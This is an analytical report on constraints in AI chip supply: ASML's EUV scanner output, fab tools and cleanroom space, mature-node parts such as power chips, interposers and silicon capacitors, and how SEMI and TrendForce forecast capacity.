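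ASML can't finish more scanners than Zeiss can supply with mirrors. The light source has more effect on each scanner's output, because a brighter source exposes wafers faster. A stronger source and faster wafer handling helped raise the rated speed of ASML's main model to 220 wafers an hour, from 160 for its predecessor. It isn't clear whether either part is causing the current shortage of scanners. In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, credited the year's higher output to suppliers, factories and installation teams in general.

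### How many scanners can ASML build?

ASML's *Financial performance* counts 48 EUV scanners in its 2025 sales, of which 44 were the standard "low-NA" type and four were high-NA. In April 2026, ASML planned to deliver at least 60 low-NA scanners that year, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, ASML (2026) had raised that to about 65 and announced plans for further growth:

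| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | sold |
| 2025 | 44 | sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | expected shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned, up 30% |
| 2028 | about 110 | under study, up another 30% |

In his October results interview, Fouquet said these increases would not meet demand in 2027 and 2028 (*ASML Holding NV*, 2026). By July, ASML had already received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. It is now taking orders for 2028, and some customers want to reserve scanners for 2029 or 2030. A chipmaker that orders its first EUV scanner now may therefore have to wait until 2028 or later.

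ASML is short of factory space too. In July, it planned to get more out of its existing buildings without adding cleanrooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The company broke ground on a large site in Eindhoven in September, but CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase won't be complete until 2029.

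Faster machines will make up some of the difference. In 2027, ASML will introduce a model rated at 260 wafers an hour, compared with the 230 that Fouquet gives for the current one. If all 110 scanners in 2028 were the new model, they could do the work of about 124 current ones. ASML also sells upgrades for scanners already in fabs. Many of these upgrades are software and take little machine time to install.

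### How many scanners does a 3 nm fab need?

The number of scanners depends on how many EUV exposures each wafer needs and how many a scanner can make:

*scanners = wafers per month × exposures per wafer ÷ exposures per scanner per month*

Neither TSMC nor ASML publishes all the inputs, so this example assumes 20 exposures per 3 nm wafer as its central case. A scanner rated at 220 wafers an hour could make about 158,000 exposures in a 30-day month if it never stopped. We assume it is available 90% of the time, close to the figure ASML gives for its high-NA machines, and runs at half its rated speed, because fine patterns often need more light than the rating allows for. That leaves about 71,000 exposures a month.

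A fab with a capacity of 10,000 wpm needs 200,000 exposures a month, or 2.8 scanners.

| For 10,000 wpm at 3 nm | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV exposures per wafer | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Actual speed, as a share of rated speed | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Exposures per scanner per month | 143,000 | 71,000 | 48,000 |
| Scanners needed | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

Under the central assumptions, one scanner prints about 43,000 wafers a year, enough for about 630,000 accelerators at the B200's die size and yields. SemiAnalysis's figures imply six or seven Rubin GPUs per wafer, which would lower the total to fewer than 300,000.

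ASML's customers will receive about 65 low-NA EUV scanners in 2026. Logic chipmakers accounted for 54% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If they also get 54% of these scanners, they will receive about 35. That is enough for roughly 125,000 wafers per month of new 3 nm capacity, nearly as much as TSMC's entire 3 nm capacity at the end of 2025 (about 130,000 wafers per month).

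So the central case suggests that scanner deliveries do not limit leading-edge output in 2026. In the high case they could, because 35 scanners would support only about 67,000 wpm, and TSMC's new 2 nm lines could take most of the scanners. Samsung and Intel also need some. However, TSMC can reuse the EUV scanners on the 5 nm lines it is converting to 3 nm.

### Who else wants the scanners?

Memory makers buy nearly as much from ASML as logic chipmakers do. *Lithography systems* (heise online, 2026) reports that they provided most of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, they accounted for 46% of its equipment sales. In a July results interview, ASML (2026) forecast that its memory revenue would grow by about 75% that year, compared with about 25% for advanced foundry logic.

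Part of this growth comes from new capacity for both HBM and ordinary DRAM. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) adds that newer DRAM generations use more EUV and immersion layers, so a memory maker needs more scanners even to process the same number of wafers.

DRAM needs far fewer EUV exposures per wafer than 3 nm logic, but accelerators require many more DRAM wafers than logic wafers. By the earlier estimate for the B300, a million GPUs need about 33,000 logic wafers and 190,000 DRAM wafers before losses. At 20 exposures per wafer, the logic requires about 660,000 exposures. The memory would require about as many if each DRAM wafer needed three or four, which is plausible for recent DRAM. A scanner that goes to SK Hynix instead of TSMC may therefore still help produce AI accelerators.

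Immersion scanners have a wider group of buyers. DUV machines print most of the layers even in chips that use EUV, so a new 3 nm fab needs them too. So do mature-node fabs, including those in China, which cannot buy EUV scanners but will still provide about 20% of ASML's 2026 revenue. ASML had planned to ship fewer immersion scanners in 2026, then sped up production to about 130, roughly the same as in 2025. It plans to raise immersion capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly again in 2028. Mature and leading-edge fabs often use different models, but in a prolonged shortage they could still compete for ASML's output.

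### The other concentrated tools

A fab also needs tools to add thin films, etch patterns into them and check the results. These markets have more suppliers than EUV, but often only two or three. Lin gives these shares:

| Tool | What it does | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Coater-developer | applies the light-sensitive coating, then develops the pattern | Screen and Tokyo Electron, 96% |
| Plasma deposition | adds thin films | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 91% |
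| Electrochemical coating | deposits metal, such as copper wiring | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 100% |
| Conductor etch | cuts patterns in conducting films | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 84% |
| Dielectric etch | cuts patterns in insulating films | Tokyo Electron, 60%; Lam Research, 36% |
| Wafer bonder | joins whole wafers | EV Group, 83%; SUSS MicroTec, 13% |

Applied Materials and Lam Research are American, Screen and Tokyo Electron are Japanese, and one bonder company is Austrian and the other German. The shares are from around 2021 and have probably changed since. They show which governments could restrict a tool, but they don't measure whether it is scarce. AMEC of China makes etching tools that TSMC has used at 7 nm and 5 nm, though not for the finest features.

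Inspection could also slow a fab down, because more complex chips need more measurements. KLA of the United States is the largest supplier of measurement machines, and ASML also sells some. Fouquet said ASML's newest tool for checking the alignment of layers is 60% faster, and that without such gains measurement would become a capacity problem, much as lithography has.

HBM production needs a different kind of bonder from the ones in the table, one that uses heat and pressure to attach DRAM dies to a stack one at a time. A million B300s contain 96 million of these dies, so HBM output depends on the number of bonders as well as the supply of DRAM wafers. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea is a major supplier of these bonders.

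Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the testers for advanced chips. If Rubin takes twice as long to test as Blackwell, Nvidia's suppliers would need twice as many testers to maintain the same GPU output.

New tools are also helping packaging companies. In 2025, ASML shipped its first scanner designed for packaging. It shrinks the mask's image to half its size instead of a quarter, so each exposure covers a larger area. ASML says the scanner is up to four times as productive as existing machines. It should help make large interposers.

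### TSMC's equipment needs in 2026

In December 2025, TSMC estimated how many tools it would have to buy to meet customer demand in 2026. By the end of the first quarter it needed 1.5 times as many, and by July 1.9 times. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, gave these figures at a trade show in September, according to UDN's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026). (박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, gives 1.25 times for the first quarter but agrees on July.)

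TSMC's spending plans rose much less than its demand for tools. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026) calculates that the midpoint of the company's 2026 capital budget grew only about 15% from January to July. Some of the extra tools may be fairly cheap packaging and testing equipment, and the budget also covers buildings. But the difference is so large that TSMC probably won't receive, or have room for, many of these tools until 2027 or later.

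Equipment also now takes up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six before, according to a TrendForce report cited in Tom's Hardware's October article on CoWoS prices. TSMC usually uses its size to negotiate discounts or extra features, but it reportedly accepted existing prices in 2026 to get its tools on time. This evidence is indirect and comes from unnamed sources, but it fits what Hou said.

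An eight-month wait for tools matters most for a packaging line or test floor that already has space. It matters less for a new wafer fab, since the owner can order most of the tools during construction.

### Tools, cleanrooms or money?

For capacity due by the end of 2027, cleanroom space is probably the slowest step. A cleanroom needs filtered air, very stable floors, and its own supplies of power, pure water and gases. A chipmaker can't fit many more tools into a full cleanroom, since an EUV scanner alone is about the size of a bus. Spending more can speed up construction only to a limited extent. TSMC is building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and 박 reports that it has trouble finding enough skilled construction workers.

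TSMC's line conversions and Micron's spending on cleanrooms both suggest that chipmakers are short of floor space. Demand for scanner upgrades has also been stronger than ASML expected. In July, it forecast that revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines would grow by over 30% in 2026, and by October it expected around 50%. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen said customers like upgrades because they add capacity within an existing footprint. (Upgrades would also sell well if chipmakers had space but couldn't get new scanners, so this evidence is weaker.)

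Equipping a finished building also takes time, at least 15 months at TSMC's second Arizona fab.

Money doesn't seem to be the main limit for the largest chipmakers, since TSMC has raised its budget and SK Hynix plans a payout to shareholders. Tools are also cheap compared with the value of the chips they make. ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter, or about €240 million each. Under the central assumptions above, a scanner would cost about €400 per accelerator even if it lasted only a year, while a frontier accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Low investment in 2023 and 2024 helped cause the cleanroom shortage, but more money can't end it quickly.

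EUV scanners could become the bottleneck from 2028, when more of the new cleanrooms open. Suppose ten of TSMC's new fabs are for leading-edge logic and each has a capacity of 30,000 wpm. At 2.8 scanners per 10,000 wpm, they would need 84 scanners, about as many low-NA scanners as ASML plans to make for all its customers in 2027. The fabs won't all open in the same year, which spreads out the demand, but memory makers will also be equipping new cleanrooms around then.

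## Which parts of AI hardware come from mature-node fabs, and can they hold up supply?

Besides accelerators, an AI server needs many cheaper chips from mature-node fabs, and in 2026 those fabs filled up too. There seems to be no documented case of a mature-node part delaying an accelerator shipment. But shortages of these parts have slowed sales of ordinary servers, and a shortage of one or two of them could plausibly hold up AI hardware by late 2027.

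### What mature-node fabs supply

TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) gives the process for most of the parts in this table:

| Part | What it does | Process | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer | connects logic dies to HBM | 65/55 nm | accelerator package |
| Silicon bridge | makes the densest of these connections | reportedly 65 and 40 nm | accelerator package |
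| Deep-trench capacitor | steadies the voltage at the logic die | 200 mm and 300 mm lines | accelerator package or substrate |
| PMICs and power transistors | lower and regulate voltage | 55 nm and older, often on 200 mm wafers | circuit board |
| Photonic chip | turns electrical signals into light and back | 300 mm mature lines | optical links |
| Server management controller | lets operators monitor and restart a server remotely | 28 nm, newest at 12 nm | circuit board |
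| FPGA (field-programmable gate array) | does logic that engineers can rewire after manufacture | 40/28 nm | various boards |

A part's location determines what a shortage of it would stop. TSMC can't finish the accelerator without interposers or bridges, whereas a shortage of power chips would leave finished accelerators with no working boards to go on.

Power chips probably account for the most extra demand. A B300's logic runs at roughly one volt, so the board has to deliver more than 1,000 amps to supply the chip's 1,400 watts. No single regulator can do that, so the board uses many small circuits, called phases, that take turns supplying current. Older designs often use extra chips that split one control signal between two phases. Liu (2026) reports in *AI server VRM shifts drive power shortages* that AI servers are moving to controllers that drive every phase directly.

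By a rough calculation, these regulators would take about 4% of TSMC's 200 mm wafer capacity if ten million GPUs were made a year. The calculation assumes 30 phases per GPU and 20 mm² of silicon per phase, both of which are guesses. A 200 mm wafer holds about 1,380 dies of that size, enough for 46 GPUs, so ten million GPUs would need about 220,000 wafers. TSMC can process around 5 million 200 mm wafers a year, according to a newspaper estimate that TrendForce cites. Power supplies and other boards need power chips too, but even several times as many wafers would be a modest share of the world's 200 mm capacity.

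Capacitors handle changes in current that are too fast for the board's regulators. When millions of transistors switch on together, the current they need jumps within nanoseconds, and the voltage sags unless charge is stored very close by. To make a deep-trench capacitor, a fab etches deep, narrow holes into silicon and lines them with thin conducting and insulating layers. The walls of the holes add surface area, so the capacitor holds much more charge than a flat one of the same size. TSMC builds these capacitors into the CoWoS-S interposer. In CoWoS-L, which has no large silicon interposer, it can place separate capacitor chips under the logic dies.

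Photonic chips are a newer source of demand. Copper links lose signal over distance, especially at high speeds, so data centres use light for longer connections. TSMC's 2024 annual report describes an optical engine that stacks an electrical chip on a photonic one. The Taiwanese foundry UMC says its 300 mm photonic process can already support links of 1.6 terabits a second. Optical links are mostly in network equipment, so a shortage would limit the size of clusters before it limited the number of accelerators.

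The market for management controllers is the most concentrated of these. DIGITIMES describes the Taiwanese designer ASPEED as dominant. ASPEED's AST2600 uses a 28 nm process, according to ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC*. ASPEED (2024) announced a 12 nm successor and expected mass production in 2025, so the newest controllers are not made on "mature" nodes as defined here.

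AI racks need many of these controllers, but making them takes very little silicon. DIGITIMES's *News tagged BMC* includes a May 2026 report that the number per rack had risen to 120. If each rack holds 72 GPUs, a million GPUs need about 1.7 million controllers. At an illustrative 50 mm² each, those would fit on about 1,300 wafers, less than 1% of what TSMC reportedly starts at 28 nm in a month.

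### Why mature-node fabs filled up in 2026

Mature-node foundries undercut one another's prices from 2023 to 2025. *AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Taiwanese foundries' prices have risen broadly since the start of 2026, as AI demand spread to power and networking chips and Chinese foundries cut prices less aggressively.

The pressure began with 200 mm wafers. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* puts average utilisation of the ten largest foundries' 200 mm fabs at about 80% in 2025 and nearly 90% in 2026. TrendForce's June update puts the 2026 average at 88%, with 90% expected in the second half.

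Much of that increase comes from fab closures. According to UDN, the market researcher Sigmaintell expects the world's 200 mm foundry capacity to shrink by 6% in 2026 and another 2% in 2027. Suppose foundries had capacity for 100 wafers in 2025 and made 80. If capacity then falls to 94 and utilisation rises to 88%, they make about 83. Output has grown by only 3%, and with capacity still at 100, utilisation would have risen only to 83%. So capacity cuts explain about two-thirds of the rise, assuming that Sigmaintell's figure also applies to the ten foundries in TrendForce's average.

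In May, TrendForce said 300 mm mature-node capacity was not yet in severe shortage. It has tightened since. Sigmaintell puts utilisation across all mature nodes at 91% in the fourth quarter of 2026, with 55 nm and 90 nm especially tight.

Prices have followed, though some of these figures are forecasts or targets:

| Wafers | Period | Price increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mm, average | between Q1 and Q2 2026 | 5–15% |
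| Several 300 mm mature nodes | between Q2 and Q3 2026 | 5–10% |
| 90 nm | Q1 2027, forecast | 8% |
| 28 nm | Q1 2027, forecast | 6% |
| UMC, average | 2027, company forecast | about 10% |
| PSMC | 2027, company target | 10–20% |
| TSMC, 28, 16 and 12 nm | 2027, unconfirmed | up to 10% |

The first two rows are TrendForce's figures and the next two are Sigmaintell's. The TSMC figure comes from Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report. In mid-November, ET Net, a Hong Kong news agency, relayed Taiwanese reports that chip designers had received notices of price increases of 10% to over 20%.

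These price increases partly reflect more expensive raw materials, so they are an imprecise measure of the shortage. They matter much less to AI companies than to makers of cheap electronics. If an accelerator needed $300 of mature-node chips, a 15% increase would add $45 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Consumer electronics companies have less room to absorb higher costs, and many were trying to postpone the increases planned for late 2026.

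### TSMC's cuts

TSMC and Samsung have been reducing 200 mm capacity since the second half of 2025. Samsung plans to close a 200 mm fab in South Korea. TSMC reportedly expects to transfer about 80% of its 200 mm capacity to its affiliate Vanguard over several years. The transfer won't reduce global capacity if Vanguard keeps the tools running, although it may interrupt production.

TSMC's reported cuts at 28 nm are larger relative to AI's needs. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Cuts 28nm Output by Over 25% Since Early 2026* (2026) relays an estimate from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that TSMC's 28 nm wafer starts fell from about 200,000 a month early in the year to 150,000 in June. The newspaper, which relies on unnamed supply-chain sources, also says that TSMC is using more of its 28 nm capacity to make interposers.

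In May, TrendForce's own analysts expected TSMC to cut 300 mm mature capacity gradually, over one to three years, partly because its leading-edge customers also need photonic chips and management controllers from mature lines. That pace is hard to reconcile with a 25% fall in about six months, unless TSMC reduced wafer starts much faster than it removed tools. The fall itself seems better established than the 25% figure.

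Some of the lost 28 nm output will make room for leading-edge chips. TrendForce cites another Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC is converting Fab 15A, its main 28 nm site, to 4 nm. TSMC is replacing old equipment with new tools, so it is mainly reusing the building and its power and water supplies. PSMC, another Taiwanese foundry, has sold its P5 fab to Micron, which needs space for memory. Because cleanrooms are scarce, an old fab can be worth more to AI companies for its building than for the power chips it could make.

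According to another report, from January, TSMC was considering shifting some of its 40–90 nm capacity to making interposers and silicon bridges. TrendForce's *TSMC May Reallocate Select 45–90nm Mature-Node Capacity to CoWoS-Related Production* (2026) adds that TSMC might also use some 200 mm sites for packaging or testing. TSMC had not notified customers of any such plan at the time.

### What UMC and PSMC told investors

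UMC and PSMC both described strong demand in October 2026. UMC's utilisation had passed 90%, according to UDN's *聯電：成熟製程明年漲10%*. The company expects AI-related products to provide 25% of its revenue within three years. It mass-produces deep-trench capacitors for phones. A version for AI and server chips, which goes inside the substrate, has passed functional tests but isn't yet mass-produced.

PSMC's statements are clearer evidence of a shortage. UDN reports that customers have signed long-term contracts for nearly 80% of its 2027 capacity for two types of power transistor. Buyers of power-management chips for AI servers are asking for three-year contracts. PSMC has also run out of cleanroom space and is looking at sites in Taiwan, Singapore and Japan for expansion after 2028.

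PSMC expects the industry to need 30,000–50,000 wafers a month for silicon capacitors, including the deep-trench type, from the second half of 2027. PSMC can make at most about 10,000 a month, because it makes them with its existing DRAM capacity. The forecast comes from one supplier, which was negotiating contracts and trying to raise prices at the time. PSMC also isn't the only supplier, since TSMC makes its own capacitors and UMC is preparing to.

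PSMC's interposer line, by contrast, had spare capacity, and the company expected it to return to full production only by the end of 2026. Weak demand or disruption from the sale of P5 could explain the spare capacity. Either way, it suggests that TSMC did not urgently need every interposer it could buy in October.

### How many wafers do interposers need?

Each CoWoS-S packaging wafer starts as one wafer of interposers. If TSMC used all of its estimated end-2026 CoWoS capacity of 130,000 wafers per month (wpm) for CoWoS-S, it would need the same number of interposer wafers.

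That volume equals 87% of the 150,000 wafers that TSMC reportedly starts each month at 28 nm, but it is a much smaller share of the whole industry's capacity. Estimates of the world's 300 mm mature-node capacity vary with which nodes they count as mature. If the total is between 1 million and 2 million wpm, a range assumed here only for scale, interposers would take 6.5–13%. Interposers without transistors also go through far fewer process steps than finished logic chips, though a fab needs extra tools to make the long vertical connections through the silicon.

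To see how much silicon CoWoS-L saves, take the 54 mm B200 package from the earlier example. It needs a bridge between the logic dies and one for each of the eight memory stacks. If each bridge is 4 mm wide and runs the full length of the edge it connects, the nine bridges have these areas:

*31 × 4 + 8 × (11 × 4) = 476 mm²*

The bridges take up about 16% of the package's 2,916 mm² area. Small pieces also waste less of a round wafer. One wafer could supply the bridges for about 130 packages, but only 16 full interposers.

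The saving shrinks once separate capacitor chips are included, since CoWoS-S has them built into the interposer. This table compares the silicon needed for 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month, or about 2.1 million packages:

| Type of package | Mature-node wafers per month |
|---|---|
| All CoWoS-S | 130,000 |
| All CoWoS-L, bridges only | about 16,000 |
| All CoWoS-L, with capacitors under half the logic area | about 41,000 |
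| All CoWoS-L, with capacitors under all the logic area | about 67,000 |

These figures ignore yield losses, and the first row is hypothetical because a 54 mm square is slightly too large for CoWoS-S. TSMC doesn't publish how much capacitor area its customers use. But the capacitors alone would take about 26,000 wafers a month in the third row and 51,000 in the fourth, so PSMC's forecast of 30,000–50,000 looks plausible if most large packages come to use separate capacitor chips.

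TSMC's needs lie between these extremes. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce forecast CoWoS-L would make up over 60% of CoWoS demand in 2025. If 60% of TSMC's CoWoS wafers are CoWoS-L and the rest are CoWoS-S, it needs about 61,000 mature-node wafers a month without separate capacitors and up to 92,000 with them. The capacity freed by the reported 28 nm reduction of 50,000 wafers a month would cover most of the lower figure if TSMC could use all of those lines for interposers.

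### The GlobalFoundries agreement

On 8 October 2026, GlobalFoundries announced an agreement to make CoWoS interposers for TSMC in New York from the first half of 2028. CNA reports that the agreement is worth $2 billion over five years. GlobalFoundries says the site will also support interposers with built-in deep-trench capacitors.

The interposers are for CoWoS-S, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*, and the companies have not disclosed how many wafers the agreement covers. As a rough guess, the agreement's value spread evenly at $400 million a year would buy 100,000–200,000 wafers at an assumed price of $2,000–4,000 each, or about 8,000–17,000 a month. TSMC may have CoWoS capacity of at least 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, so GlobalFoundries would supply interposers for perhaps 4–8% of it. The share could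 be smaller at first, because production has to ramp up.

The agreement gives TSMC an American source of interposers, which matters to customers who want a package made entirely in the United States. It may also free some of TSMC's own floor space. But it leaves CoWoS assembly with TSMC and its partners, so it can't relieve a shortage of packaging lines.

GlobalFoundries has made mature-node chips for many years, and an interposer is simpler than most of them. The company still needs well over a year before production starts to ramp up, because it has to add capacity and qualify the product with TSMC.

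### Is total capacity ample and qualified capacity scarce?

People who play down mature-node shortages can argue that the world has plenty of old fabs and that only the qualified ones are scarce. Total capacity is 91% utilised, so little of it is idle. But most of it serves products such as display drivers and camera sensors, whose buyers AI companies can outbid, so a lot of capacity could still shift to AI hardware.

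UMC's forecast gives an idea of how much. Even if AI-related products reach 25% of its wafers, AI buyers could in principle quadruple their use by taking everything else. With HBM in late 2025, the same calculation left room for growth of only 3%. (UMC's 25% refers to revenue, so the share of wafers may be lower.)

TrendForce reports that Taiwanese foundries are already moving capacity from display drivers and camera sensors to power chips, and that the displaced customers are going to China. Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of new 300 mm mature capacity. They can help AI supply by taking over these orders, even if they make no parts for AI servers.

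But China doesn't have much idle capacity. Its 200 mm foundries were the first to fill up in 2026, according to TrendForce, and its power-chip makers were raising prices by July (Li, 2026, *China power chip makers raise prices*). Some server companies also don't want Chinese parts, so world capacity overstates the supply they can use. Liu's industry sources attribute the power-chip shortage to this move away from Chinese suppliers, low inventories and fast-growing AI demand.

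Changing foundries takes time even when the new one has spare capacity. Each foundry has its own design rules, so a chip designer usually has to redo the layout and order new masks. The new fab then makes test wafers, and the designer and its customers check that the chips are reliable. TrendForce says new designs typically need nearly a year to get from tape-out, when the designer sends the finished layout to the fab, to mass production. Power chips are especially hard to move because they use a specialized process, BCD (bipolar-CMOS-DMOS), which combines control circuits with high-voltage transistors. A fab that makes camera sensors can't quickly switch to making power chips.

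A year is still much shorter than the two to four years a new leading-edge fab takes. Designers can also avoid the scarcest production lines. PSMC has moved some power-management chips from an old 150 nm process to 55 nm, and its versions for AI servers have started to ship in volume. ASPEED's newer controllers don't need 28 nm wafers. Some designers can use CoWoS-R, which avoids silicon interposers, if they can accept wires no finer than 2 micrometres.

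So the claim is about half right. Qualified capacity is scarce, which limits how quickly AI companies can get more parts. Total capacity is also nearly full, but that matters less to AI companies, mainly because they would be among the last customers to go without. A shortage of mature-node parts therefore seems more likely to delay accelerator output by months than to cap it for years.

### Have shortages delayed AI hardware?

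The closest documented case concerns ordinary servers. In April 2026, TrendForce's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026) reported much longer waits for two types of mature-node chip:

| Part for general servers | Earlier lead time | New lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Power-management chips | 21–26 weeks | 35–40 weeks |
| Management controllers | 11–16 weeks | 21–26 weeks |

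TrendForce cut its growth forecast for 2026 total server shipments from almost 20% to about 13%. Mature-node parts were only part of the reason, since waits for processors and circuit boards had reached nearly a year. Suppliers gave AI servers priority because they are more profitable, and TrendForce still expected AI server shipments to grow by about 28%. It saw some risk of delays for AI servers with custom accelerators, which it attributed to the time companies such as Meta and Amazon need to test and tune their chips.

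By June, the outlook had improved. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) raised the forecast for total shipments and put AI server growth above 28%. Shortages had affected purchases of general servers, while AI customers had secured their components in advance (Lee, 2026, *General-purpose server demand exceeds expectations; component shortages expected to normalize in 3Q26*). But in July the server maker Inventec warned that shortages would widen and could reduce shipments. The main gaps were in memory and processors (Lee, 2026, *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*), which again suggests that mature nodes are not the main constraint.

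Unlike the carmakers that ran short of cheap chips in 2021, AI companies order early and are among their suppliers' most profitable customers. They can also afford to hold several months' stock of a part that costs a few dollars.

The lack of documented delays is still fairly weak evidence that none happened. One of Lee's supply-chain sources said that some companies don't want to discuss shortages because they fear suppliers will send scarce parts elsewhere. A short delay might also not show up in quarterly figures, or outsiders could mistake it for a memory shortage. Giving AI servers priority also has a downside for AI companies, because their agents need general servers too.

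Some suppliers report unmet demand. ASPEED's chairman said in June that his company's main limit was supply-chain capacity, not orders, according to DIGITIMES's *Aspeed sees 2027 demand surge as agentic AI tightens supply chain capacity*. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) describes chip designers in its headline as having "orders but no supply". Industry sources cited in *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) expect the shortage to last longer than the one that followed the pandemic.

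Of the parts in the first table, silicon capacitors look most likely to hold up accelerator supply. They go inside or directly beneath the accelerator, so buyers can't add them later, and PSMC expects demand from late 2027 to reach three to five times its maximum output. Designers could use fewer capacitors, but the chip might have to run more slowly to keep its voltage stable. Whether a shortage develops depends largely on how soon UMC's version reaches volume production and how much TSMC makes for itself.

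## What do mature-node capacity forecasts measure, and how well have they held up?

In late 2024, TrendForce expected mature-node foundries to have idle capacity and weak prices throughout 2025. Two years later, about 91% of mature-node capacity was in use and prices were rising. Forecasts of total capacity, meaning how many wafers the world's fabs could process, have been much more accurate. The best known come from SEMI, the chip manufacturing industry's trade association, whose 2023 forecast for 2026 still looks accurate to within about 2%. Capacity is easier to predict than a shortage, which also depends on demand and on what each fab makes.

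### How forecasters count fabs

SEMI works from a list of factories. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) covers 1,612 fabs and production lines, including 150 future ones "with varying probabilities" of starting volume production. SEMI's analysts collect the details of each project from company filings, spending plans, investor presentations and production schedules, and fill the gaps with their own estimates. In simplified form, the calculation is:

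*future capacity = existing lines + (planned capacity × share of tools installed) for each new line − closures*

Suppose a company plans a 40,000 wpm fab, with the building finished at the start of 2027 and tools for 10,000 wpm installed every six months after that. If the plan holds, the fab adds 20,000 wpm by the end of that year. If construction runs six months late, it adds only 10,000. A forecaster who weights the original plan by a 70% chance of going ahead would count 14,000.

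SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) tracks 424 lines, including research and pilot lines. Between the June and third-quarter editions, SEMI updated 163 of them, more than a third. It also added 14 lines and recorded one closure. Companies tend to announce new fabs years ahead and closures much later, so such a list probably captures growth sooner than shrinkage.

TrendForce explains less about its method in its press releases, but it names the projects behind its forecasts. TrendForce's *Mature Process Capacity to Grow 6% in 2025; Chinese Foundries Lead Expansion* (2024) listed TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and new fabs at the Chinese foundries SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip. So TrendForce probably counts capacity fab by fab too.

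### Why installed capacity isn't output

Output depends on utilisation as well as installed capacity, and a fab can lose capacity without removing any tools. If its machines can perform 60 million process steps a month and each wafer needs 600, its capacity is 100,000 wpm. Switching to a newer process with 750 steps cuts that to 80,000 wpm. SEMI (2026) warns that such changes are slowing growth in effective memory capacity. It expects memory makers to spend 11% more on 300 mm equipment in 2027 than in 2026, but expects their capacity to rise only from 4.1 million to 4.2 million wpm. Much of the money probably pays for newer processes, although some of the tools won't add capacity until 2028.

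Some of the capacity isn't available to outside chip designers. SEMI (2023) expected 300 mm capacity for analog and power chips to grow by 30% a year from 2022 to 2026, compared with 12% for foundries. Much of that analog and power capacity belongs to companies such as Texas Instruments and Infineon, which make chips of their own design. AI server makers can buy finished power chips from them, but a company that designs its own power chip needs a foundry with a suitable process.

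### The main forecasts

SEMI's 300 mm reports count wafers of that size, but its industry-wide reports convert all wafers to 200 mm equivalents by area, so one 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25. In January, SEMI (2025) put 2025 capacity for 7 nm and below at 2.2 million wafers in 200 mm equivalents. That is about 978,000 wafers of 300 mm, close to the 982,000 in SEMI's June report (2025).

TrendForce mostly forecasts foundry capacity. Its best-known forecast of China's share is *China’s Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023), and SemiMedia's *Global foundry revenue to grow 20% in 2025, driven by high-performance computing* (2024) reports a later one. The newest forecasts for 200 mm wafers are in SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) and TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026).

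| Publisher and date | Scope | Node definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI, March 2023 | all chips, 300 mm | all nodes | 9.6 million wpm in 2026, 25% of it in China |
| SEMI, January 2025 | all chips and wafer sizes, in 200 mm equivalents | advanced: 7 nm and below; mature: 50 nm and above | 33.6 million wpm in 2025, with 2.2 million advanced and 14 million mature |
| SEMI, June 2025 | all chips, 300 mm | advanced: 7 nm and below | 11.1 million wpm in 2028, with 1.4 million advanced |
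| SEMI, Q3 2026 | all chips, 300 mm | all nodes | growth of 7% in 2026, then about 8% a year to 2029 |
| SEMI, Q3 2026 | all chips, 200 mm | all nodes | 7.9 million wpm in 2026, up 3% |
| TrendForce, October 2023 | foundries | mature: 28 nm and older; advanced: 16 nm and below | mature to advanced about 7:3; China's share of mature 29% in 2023 and 33% in 2027 |
| TrendForce, October 2024 | ten largest mature-node foundries | mature: 28 nm and older | growth of 6% in 2025; Chinese share above 25% by year-end |
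| TrendForce, via SemiMedia, October 2024 | mature capacity by region | mature: 28 nm and older | mainland China 47% in 2027 |
| TrendForce, May 2026 | 200 mm | all nodes | capacity shrinking until mid-2027 |

SEMI also has a "mainstream" category from 8 to 45 nm, which it expected to pass 15 million wpm in 2025. Adding this to its mature category would make 86% of the world's capacity mature, but the mainstream category probably includes most DRAM capacity, which foundry customers can't use for logic, as well as 10 to 16 nm processes that TrendForce calls advanced.

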